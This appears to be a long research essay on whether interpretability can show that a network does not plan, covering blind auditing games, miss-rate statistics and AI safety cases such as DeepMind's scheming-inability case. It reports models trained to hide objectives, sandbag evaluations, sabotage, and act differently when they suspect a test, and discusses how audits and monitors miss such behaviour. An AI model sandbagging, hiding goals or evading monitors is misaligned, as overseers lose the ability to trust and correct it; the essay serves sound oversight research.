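Better proof methods would still need a precise statement to prove. Reluplex and compact proofs prove properties of inputs and outputs, and "does not plan" isn't one of these. Suppose one chess network searches for its moves, another looks them up in a table, and both give the same output for every position. Any statement about inputs and outputs is true of both networks or of neither, so it can't be equivalent to "does not plan".

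A formal definition would therefore have to mention activations. Researchers can state narrow claims this way, for example that no linear probe on layer 10 predicts the move after next more than 5 percentage points better than chance on a fixed list of positions. But a definition that allows only certain encodings would miss some networks that plan, and one that allows any decoder would count almost every network as representing the future, because a powerful decoder can do the planning itself. Requiring the network's output to depend on the decoded plan helps, but Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that several incompatible explanations could pass such a causal test. No generally accepted definition avoids these problems.

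It may be more practical to prove that a network always makes the same choice as a short program that contains no search. This claim concerns only inputs and outputs, so a verifier could in principle check it. On the inputs the proof covers, the network would behave exactly as the program does, even if it planned internally. Nobody has such a program for a language model, but one might be possible for a small controller. The proof would also help with agents that pursue the wrong goal without searching. For example, anyone who read the spacecraft lander's three rules could see that the lander would fly to a red crater.

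## Measuring how often a method misses a planner

Where nobody has such a program, the claim that a network doesn't plan has to depend on null results. Null results are strong evidence only if the method rarely misses a planner. Researchers can measure how often it misses one by testing it on networks they already know to plan.

### Testing a method blind

The procedure resembles the trial of a medical test:

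1. One team assembles networks that plan and networks that don't, and gives each a code number.
2. A second team, which doesn't know how many there are of each kind, decides what result will count as finding a plan and then applies the method to every network.
3. The second team records a verdict on each network before the first team reveals the answers.
4. The teams count the misses among the planners and the false alarms among the non-planners.

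The second team has to commit in advance because it is much easier to find something when you know it is there. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried several techniques after their blind test had ended. The results looked promising, but the researchers don't treat them as strong evidence that the techniques would have worked during the test.

The non-planners are included to catch a method that never misses a planner only because it reports planning in every network. They are harder to assemble than the planners, because the first team can't be sure that a trained network doesn't plan without the certificate that the method is supposed to help provide. One way around this is to build the networks to specification.

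### Networks built around a known program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One example program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The compiler uses an MLP to check whether each token is "x" and an attention head to average the results, and it gives each variable its own direction in the residual stream. Other example programs sort numbers and check brackets. In principle, someone could compile a small route-finding program and a lookup table with the same outputs, which would give one network known to plan and another known not to.

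But compiled networks are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights are zero and they have no superposition, so a method could find every plan in them without facing most of the difficulties of trained networks. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a talk about work in progress, Garriga-Alonso reported a similar problem with toy models that had rewards built into them. It was very easy to find how they planned, and he came to think they were unrealistic.

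Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, tried to get more realistic networks by training them to contain a chosen circuit. They decide in advance which component should carry which variable of a reference program. During training, they swap that component's activations between two inputs, make the matching swap in the program, and penalize the network if the two outputs differ. An earlier version of this training left all the other components free, and some of them ended up affecting the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second penalty,

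$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \text{output on } b \text{ with } V \text{ set to its value on } s\big),$$

where $V$ is a component outside the circuit, $b$ and $s$ are two inputs, and $y_b$ is the right answer for $b$. The network does best if changing $V$ never changes its answer.

Gupta and colleagues produced 86 small transformers in this way, 85 from compiled programs and one for a simplified version of the Mary-and-John task. The networks' weights are distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks, and their circuits seem harder to find than those in the compiled versions. They tried five circuit-finding methods on 16 of these networks and could clearly separate two methods that had looked about equally good in an earlier comparison on a few tasks.

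The guarantee is limited because the second penalty covers only inputs from the task. When the researchers set components to zero, some outside the circuit did affect the output. They suggest the circuits may not be entirely true, though this technique, zero ablation, is also widely regarded as unreliable. The training also left the networks with very small gradients, which may be why some gradient-based methods did badly. If so, those methods' low scores are partly due to how the researchers built the test.

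### A planner that nobody planted

The Sokoban agent is a useful contrast because it learned to plan from ordinary rewards. Taufeeque and colleagues proposed it as a model organism, a simple case studied to learn about harder ones. The evidence that it plans comes from its behaviour, from steering and from a channel-by-channel analysis, so one method can be tested against evidence from the others. In 2024 they failed to find competing plans in this network, which with hindsight is a documented miss.

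Snapshots of the agent from different stages of training could supply more cases, since they should differ in how much they plan. The benefit from extra thinking time appeared mostly within the first 70 million steps, then kept growing on hard levels and shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a network without memory on the same game, but it might still plan within a single pass, so it can't be assumed to be a non-planner.

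However, all of these cases come from one game and closely related training runs. Researchers have found the main algorithm in five networks, which give at most five cases of one mechanism.

### What auditing games have found

Nobody can yet install a known planning algorithm in a large language model, but researchers can train one to have a hidden behaviour and challenge others to find it, in what they call an auditing game. The games described here test for behaviours rather than planning, and investigators can often find a behaviour just by talking to the model. Even so, these games give some of the best blind evidence on how often careful investigators miss something in a model of realistic size.

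In a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, a model had a hidden objective that involved exploiting errors in reward models, the automated scorers that developers use to train language models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. People can't play the game again once they know the answer, so Anthropic replaced them with AI agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. An agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the same game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, and the rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning.

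A different agent received a description of a behaviour and had to write a test for it. Its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. This task is closer to detecting planning because the investigator knows what to look for, but the tests examined only what the models did.

Sheshadri and colleagues built the largest of these test sets. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, and used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, with up to ten guesses each time.

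| Test | Hidden behaviours found | Benign models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues' game, human teams | By 3 of 4 teams (one model) | None included |
| Anthropic's red-teaming agent | 7 of 10 | Not reported |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | 35.5% of attempts | None included |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58.0% of attempts | None included |
| Taylor and colleagues, before any retraining | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
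| Treutlein and colleagues, human and agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

The last two tests both included benign models but had very different results. In Taylor and colleagues' game, some models deliberately underperformed in evaluations. A separate team had given the models distracting habits, such as double negatives, which caused errors by both the probes and the people. Even when the investigators could also retrain the models, they classified only two of the five correctly. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide it. A human auditor working with an AI agent classified all five models correctly within two hours, but the agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the saboteurs.

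The best tool in the AuditBench study had a second model write many varied openings for the model under investigation to complete, and used none of that model's internals. Tools that do use internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models with the stronger training against confessing.

Some of those failures came after the tool had worked. In models that cheat on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder picked out features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A miss rate therefore describes the whole procedure, including the investigator and the time allowed, and a rate measured for one team may not hold for another team using the same probe.

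### How many planners a test needs

Suppose a method finds all $n$ planners in a blind test. If its true miss rate is $m$ and the cases are independent, the probability of this perfect score is $(1-m)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $m$ is the value at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

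The approximation $3/n$ works well for about 30 cases or more.

| Planners tested, all found | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

To claim a miss rate of at most 1%, researchers need about 300 planners and no misses. With one miss they need about 470.

By this measure, Treutlein and colleagues' perfect score is compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%. Finding seven behaviours out of ten gives an upper bound of 61%, so the two results are about equally weak evidence of a low miss rate. Taylor and colleagues similarly decline to estimate detection rates from their own work, which covered ten models and one team of investigators.

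A method also needs a miss rate well below 1% to have a good chance of passing. If it misses 1% of planners, it will find all 300 only about 5% of the time. If it misses 0.1%, it will find them all about 74% of the time.

The harder requirement is independence. If 300 networks come from 10 families, each with 30 networks trained in nearly the same way, a method that misses one network in a family will probably miss others. A standard correction for this is

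$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho},$$

where $k$ is the number of networks in each family and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a family. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 300 networks are worth about 19 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 15%. If every network in a family gives the same result, they are worth only 10. A perfect score provides no information about $\rho$, because there are no misses to compare, so researchers have to estimate it from how they made the networks. The 16 attempts on each model in the AuditBench study are useful for comparing tools, but they don't turn 56 models into 896 cases. The main results also all come from versions of one Llama model.

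### Planted behaviour may be easier to find

Even 300 independent cases would establish a miss rate only for networks like those tested. A safety argument is about a network whose planning, if it has any, arose in ordinary training, so the measured rate may not apply to it.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give a good reason to expect a difference. They studied 33 models fine-tuned to have some unusual property, such as false beliefs about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original version on unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. For one of the cake models, decoding this difference produced words such as "Culinary". An AI agent that received such readings was more than twice as good as agents that could only chat with the models at identifying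 the general aim of the training, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

This method compares a model with a copy from before the planting. If a model gradually learns to plan throughout pretraining, no single earlier copy isolates the change. Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that the training method strongly affects how easily tools can detect a planted quirk. They expect quirks from earlier stages of training to be harder to detect, because the signal would be more diffuse and more entangled with everything else the model learns. They didn't test this, but if they are right, planning learned during pretraining should be among the hardest to detect.

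Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 models with quirks of this kind. The logit lens revealed a quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Damage from the training seems to have hidden the quirks. A note from Arcadia Alignment, *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, also argues for more natural test models. Because planting can bias the measured miss rate in either direction, researchers can't correct for it simply by adding a safety margin.

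The small size of the test networks creates a similar problem. Gupta and colleagues call their benchmark a worst-case analysis, since a method that can't find the right circuit in a tiny network won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models. This is a good reason to reject a method that fails, unless an artefact such as the small gradients caused the failure, but it gives little reason to trust a method that passes. For example, the small probes that read the Sokoban agent's plans work because the agent stores them square by square, and a language model has no board to organise its plans this way.

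### Making the test more representative

One response is to vary how the test networks learn. The AuditBench investigators succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, averaged over tools. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on many types because nobody knows which most resembles future models. For planning, researchers could tune a method on some families of networks and measure its miss rate on others. If the rate barely changed across families and network sizes, applying it to a new network would be more reasonable. Researchers should also report the highest miss rate for any family, since an average can hide a type of planner that the method nearly always misses.

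Researchers can also make planted cases more natural. In the study by Minder and colleagues, mixing unrelated data into the training removed most of the readable traces, though it sometimes weakened the planted property. Wang and colleagues instead average the weights of the trained model with those of the original:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}.$$

A smaller $q$ preserves more of the original model's abilities but weakens the planted behaviour, so the aim is to choose a value that keeps enough of both.

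A team could also design planners that the method is likely to miss, much as the opposing team did for Taylor and colleagues. The $3/n$ bound then wouldn't estimate the miss rate for ordinary networks, because the team chose the cases for their difficulty. But if the method still found nearly all of them, it would be harder to argue that it succeeds only on easy targets. Natural planners might still be difficult in a way that the team didn't think of. Taylor and colleagues note that their models may be harder to detect than ones that arise by accident, but also easier to restore to full performance through training.

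The most convincing test cases would be networks whose planning researchers had established without looking inside them. If the test set contained only planners found with probes and patching, those methods would score well partly because the set would exclude the planners they miss.

The star graphs that Xu, Jettkant and Ruis used could avoid this problem. A model can beat chance on them only by using links further along the path, so above-chance accuracy is evidence of planning regardless of the model's activations. Transformers with 1.6 million parameters can learn short versions of the task, so it would be practical to train hundreds of them with different designs and data. Models that stay at chance on longer paths could serve as likely non-planners, though they might still trace part of a path.

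Fine-tuned Qwen models also learned this task, so they can serve as larger planners to test. But fine-tuning on star graphs is narrow training, which could leave the same kind of readable traces as a planted quirk. GPT-5.4 learned the task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. An open model that could do the same would be a much better test case, because outside researchers could inspect its activations.

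## What a safety argument based on absence would have to show

Even a method that rarely fails to detect planning would supply only part of an argument that a system is safe. Someone would still have to say which system the result covers, how long it stays valid, and why a system that doesn't plan is unlikely to do harm. Engineers in fields such as aviation, rail and nuclear power present this kind of argument as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

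### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

For a lift that carries up to ten people, the *claim* is that the lift won't fall. The *argument* is that its cable can hold much more than the weight of ten people, and the *evidence* is a series of load tests. A *defeater* is a reason the argument might fail. If the engineers tested a new cable and the lift's cable has since rusted, their tests are poor evidence about the lift. They can answer this defeater by inspecting the cable, or by limiting the claim to lifts with cables less than five years old.

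The rusted cable means that the tests no longer support the claim, but it doesn't show that the lift will fall. Most defeaters for null results work the same way. Self-repair, for example, means that an ablation test could have given the same result even if the network did plan, but it isn't evidence that the network plans.

### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The closest real example is a safety case that Google DeepMind published in May 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerns scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend. DeepMind claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in its deployment even if it had such goals. The argument had two steps:

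- To cause severe harm, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about its own deployment and being able to use them.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The evidence for the second step came from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

Six outside reviewers then spent about four person-months on the safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues praised the case's clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish it. But they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide whether to deploy a model or meant it as exploratory research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, so some of their criticisms may concern a use DeepMind never intended.

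The reviewers found the scope of the case too vague to assess. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition, which was roughly more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the claim covered the model alone or the model together with its tools, memory and monitors. The reviewers' own description of a deployed system had eleven components, and DeepMind had tested only the language model.

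The safety case was also vague about how long it would hold. DeepMind limited it to immediate successors of the model within four months, but named no measurable change that would end it sooner. Meanwhile, the company would be working to improve the abilities whose absence the case relied on. Situational awareness makes an agent more useful, and stealth draws on planning, which developers also want. A case based on the absence of planning would have the same problem.

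The reviewers also thought the test results supported a narrower conclusion than DeepMind drew. Nine of the eleven awareness tests checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted all eleven as about three distinct tests. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini doesn't reliably show the behaviours tested, and weak support for the claim that it lacks the awareness that would matter in deployment. A model could be aware of its situation without acting on it, and DeepMind had not used interpretability to check for this.

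### Does severe harm require exceptional stealth?

DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill to commit sabotage. The reviewers looked for counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, losing over $460 million. In both cases, a change got past the ordinary checks and into a critical system without anyone needing stealth.

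These examples are weaker than they look because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were also accidents, while most of DeepMind's reasoning is about deliberate, covert harm. DeepMind could respond by limiting its claim to harm from scheming, but someone could make a similar change on purpose, and it might pass the same checks.

The reviewers also objected that the deployment can supply some of what the model lacks, which narrowing the claim wouldn't address. A prompt may include facts about the model's situation, and a program around the model can chain together steps that each look harmless.

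A safety case based on the absence of planning would replace DeepMind's premise with "severe harm requires internal planning". Both objections to DeepMind's premise also apply to this one. The update that crashed 8.5 million computers did no planning, and a program around a network can supply the search that the network lacks, as Leela's tree search does.

### The 2024 sketches

DeepMind's case resembles one of three arguments that Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, had sketched the year before. A developer could argue that its system is unable to scheme, that the system couldn't cause unacceptable harm by scheming, or that safeguards would stop it. They divided the risk into three factors:

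$$P(\text{harm from scheming}) = P(\text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{will scheme} \mid \text{can}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{will scheme}).$$

Evidence that a network does no planning would mainly reduce the first factor, because they defined scheming as involving complex, multi-step plans. They acknowledged that many of the assumptions behind these arguments had not yet been confidently satisfied.

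In 2024, they thought that frontier models were only on the verge of being capable of the reasoning that scheming requires, and that people could still oversee such reasoning easily with dedicated effort. This is less true now. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A safety case therefore can't rely as much on reading a model's text, so evidence about its internal planning is more important.

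### A sample case

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to sort incoming emails by urgency. The model reads one email at a time and outputs one of five labels. It has no tools and no memory of earlier emails. The hospital claims that this version of the model, used in this way, does not search over possible futures and is therefore unlikely to cause serious harm. To support the claim, it would have to do six things:

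1. Define search precisely enough for researchers to recognize it.
2. State which inputs and deployment conditions the claim covers.
3. Test the model with methods whose miss rate is known.
4. Account for the computation that those tests leave unexplained.
5. Say which changes to the model or its tools would end the case.
6. Show that a model without search is unlikely to do serious harm.

This is an unusually easy example. An agent that writes and runs code for hours would make almost every item on the list harder.

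### Stating the claim

Researchers already have working definitions of planning, such as the one Bush and colleagues used for their Sokoban agent. The hospital could test its definition on well-understood networks. The definition should count the Sokoban network as searching, for example, but not a network that reads its next step from a stored table. It would fail if a network that didn't meet it could still do what people are worried about. It would also fail if experts could apply it to the same network and disagree, as two groups did about rhyming in Qwen3 32B.

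There is no clear line between search and heuristics, so any sharp definition will be a simplification. Two reviewers of DeepMind's case have since written about this kind of problem with other colleagues in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses the term "felicitous falsehoods" for simplifications that are true enough for the decision at hand, and recommends that safety cases justify them. The hospital could probably justify its definition, since it matters little whether weighing one label against another counts as a very small search. The definition would be harder to justify for an agent that manages a power grid, where the borderline cases might be dangerous.

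The deployment conditions are the easiest part of the case to support. Ordinary software can limit the length of each email, reject any output that isn't one of the five labels, and erase everything before the next email arrives. Engineers can read and test that software. This part of the case fails if the software has a bug or someone later removes a limit.

The inputs are much harder to cover. Anyone can send the hospital an email, so a test on a million old emails leaves out whatever a stranger might write tomorrow. A single email that makes the model search would disprove the claim as stated. The hospital could argue instead that a model with only five possible outputs can't do much harm even if it searches. That may be a good argument, but it relies on the limit on outputs, so the hospital would no longer need to show that the model doesn't plan.

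### Testing the model

Researchers have found planning in real networks with probes, patching and sparse features, but nobody has measured how often these methods miss planning across a large and varied set of planners. Even if a method detected planning in all of 300 independent planners, that would only show that it misses at most about 1% of planners like those. The hospital would also have to argue that its model resembles the test networks.

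Several things could defeat this part of the case:

- Researchers find a planner, trained in the ordinary way, that all the methods miss.
- The methods turn out to share a blind spot, so that several null results count as little more than one. DeepMind's nine similar tests had this problem.
- The model stores information in a way that none of the test networks did.

A network trained against a detector may also learn to evade it, so the hospital would need to know whether any of its detectors had been used in training.

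### Accounting for the rest

A null result covers only the parts of the network that the methods can read. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, 2% to 4% of neuron poles remained unexplained, and other measures of coverage are far less favourable. The hospital could build a reduced model from the parts that researchers understand and check whether it gives the same labels as the full model. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* lists stricter tests, including causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace activations in every way that should make no difference if their explanation is right. If performance falls, the explanation has left something out. None of these tests is conclusive, as the same essay acknowledges.

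This part of the case fails if the unexplained computation can change the label on an important email. It also fails if the parts researchers understand jointly perform a search that nobody noticed. Lindsey reports that a complete account of a large model's mechanisms has been difficult to produce, so the hospital shouldn't expect to get one.

A developer who wants to show that an email classifier does no planning might do better to use a simpler model. If a classifier that adds up a score for each word sorts emails almost as well as a neural network, engineers can read every weight and see that it does no search. A developer of general-purpose agents doesn't have this option, because no system that simple can do the same work.

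### When the case expires

The hospital can prove that it is still running the model it tested by comparing cryptographic hashes of the tested and deployed weights. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file would change it. Further training would alter the weights, so the hospital would have to repeat its tests or show that the training could not have introduced search. Showing this could be difficult, because a small change in training can have a large effect on planning, as it did on the star graphs.

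Adding tools can invalidate the safety argument without changing the model's weights. If the hospital gives the model a memory, lets it write replies, or runs it repeatedly until a checking program accepts the result, the whole system may be able to plan even though the model passed every test. The reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend that developers state in advance what evidence would overturn the conclusion and which events require a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in measured abilities or a wider deployment.

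These rules are harder to apply when one company trains the model and another adds the tools. Barrett and colleagues described a fictional robotics company that wants a coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. The company could use a safety case for the model as part of its own, but developers of frontier models don't currently offer them. In this example, the agent's abilities might also grow before the case expires, and the company might respond too slowly after detecting a problem. By then, robots already sold to customers could be running code that the agent wrote, so switching the agent off wouldn't remove the danger.

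### From no search to low risk

Even perfect evidence that the model doesn't search would leave the risk from everything else it does. If $S$ means that the model searches, the total risk is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(S)\,P(\text{harm} \mid S) + P(\text{not } S)\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{not } S).$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the hospital initially puts the probability that the model searches at 50%, and the chance of serious harm at 2% if it searches and 0.5% if it doesn't. The total risk is then 1.25%. If good null results reduce the probability of search to 1%, the total risk falls to about 0.52%. A proof that the model never searches would reduce it only to 0.5%.

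Better tests for planning can therefore do little more to reduce this hospital's risk. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from mistakes the model can make without search. For example, it might have learned that emails from one department are rarely urgent, and so give an urgent one low priority. Accuracy tests and having staff check a sample of low-priority emails would probably reduce the risk more than further interpretability research.

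Some evidence supports a more limited premise, that sophisticated and deliberate harm requires planning. Compressed planners do worse than search programs in some unfamiliar situations, and scheming, as Balesni and colleagues define it, involves multi-step plans. But agents can pursue the wrong goal without searching, and a model can write its plans down instead of making them internally. A developer could limit the claim to scheming within a single forward pass and make separate arguments about other kinds of harm. The reviewers similarly recommended that DeepMind narrow its top-level claim or add arguments about the other ways harm could occur.

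The estimator ARC hopes to build would avoid this step by estimating the probability of catastrophic failure directly. ARC would then train the network to reduce that probability.

### How the demand rises with the stakes

How strong the case must be depends on how people intend to use it. If the hospital already has good safeguards and uses a null result only as supporting evidence, the method needs only to be somewhat more likely to find nothing in a network that doesn't plan than in one that does. The main danger is that people become less careful after seeing the result. James Henry, who works on interpretability tools, warns in *Whatever the Odds* (2026) that even a clean reading could falsely reassure people.

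The result matters much more if it is the only safeguard. Suppose that half of all networks like this one plan, that the method rarely gives false alarms, and that only a planner could cause severe harm. If the method misses a share $m$ of planners, and a missed planner has a probability $h$ of causing severe harm, the risk after a null result is roughly $m \times h$. The table shows how many independent planners the method would have to find, without missing any, to show with 95% confidence that the risk is acceptable.

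| Acceptable risk of severe harm | Planners needed with other safeguards ($h$ = 1 in 10,000) | Planners needed with no other safeguard ($h$ = 1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 300,000 | 30 million |

The reviewers of DeepMind's case say that systems capable of severe harm typically have to meet a standard of about one failure in a billion, and that no known method can show this through behavioural testing alone. Null results from interpretability couldn't show it either, since nobody can assemble 30 million independent planners. A developer who wanted to rely only on the absence of planning would need a proof, or limits on the system so strict that planning couldn't do much damage.

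The other parts of the case also have to become stronger. If each of the six items on the hospital's list had a 95% chance of being right, and their errors were independent, there would be only a 74% chance that all six were right. To be 99% sure of the whole case, the hospital would need to be about 99.8% sure of each item.

### Interpretability as one layer

Nanda's proposal to treat interpretability as one layer of defence requires much less than a safety argument based on absence would. His interpretability team at Google DeepMind has since worked in line with that view, and now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well and where its skills give it an advantage.

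In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example. Henry describes the experiment in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026). The model never took the misaligned action in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in more than 80% of them it said it suspected a test. When researchers steered its activations away from directions that seemed to represent this suspicion, it mentioned tests less often. With some of those directions, it took the misaligned action in as many as 8% or 9% of cases. Steering with random directions had neither effect.

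This is good evidence that the perfect score depended partly on the model's awareness of being tested. The researchers found this without a full account of the model. But Anthropic doesn't think the model was scheming, and even the steered model did no worse than its predecessor. The experiment also showed that something was present in the model, which is easier than showing that something is absent.

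Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. For years it mainly tried to explain models completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. According to Lindsey, it now prioritises work that could help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned thinking that they don't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

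The two teams' decisions suggest that a developer who needs a complete explanation soon is unlikely to get one, though they don't show that complete explanations are impossible. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute warns that even for monitoring, the limits of many techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

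### Predictors trained to have no goals

Bengio and colleagues' proposal for a "Scientist AI" relies more on training than on inspection. A safety case for such a predictor would have to show that the system has no goals of its own but, unlike the hospital's, would not have to show that it does no planning. A good predictor of human behaviour may have to represent people's plans and work out where they lead. The case could therefore hold even if look-ahead were found inside the system, and a failure to find any wouldn't prove that the system has no goals.

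The case would depend on whether the argument about training holds for real networks. Proofs about training often assume an ideal result, as Wu and colleagues' proof about myopic models does, but actual training may fall short of it. Later training could also undo the guarantee, for instance if a developer rewarded the predictor for what happened after people acted on its answers. Researchers could use interpretability to look for signs of a goal. Finding none would be more convincing here than for an ordinary model if the training method had already made goals unlikely.

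But neither the training nor the inspection would cover how people use the finished predictor. A simple program could use the predictor to estimate which of several actions was most likely to achieve some goal, carry out that action, and repeat. The program and the predictor together would then be an agent, even though the predictor's weights hadn't changed.
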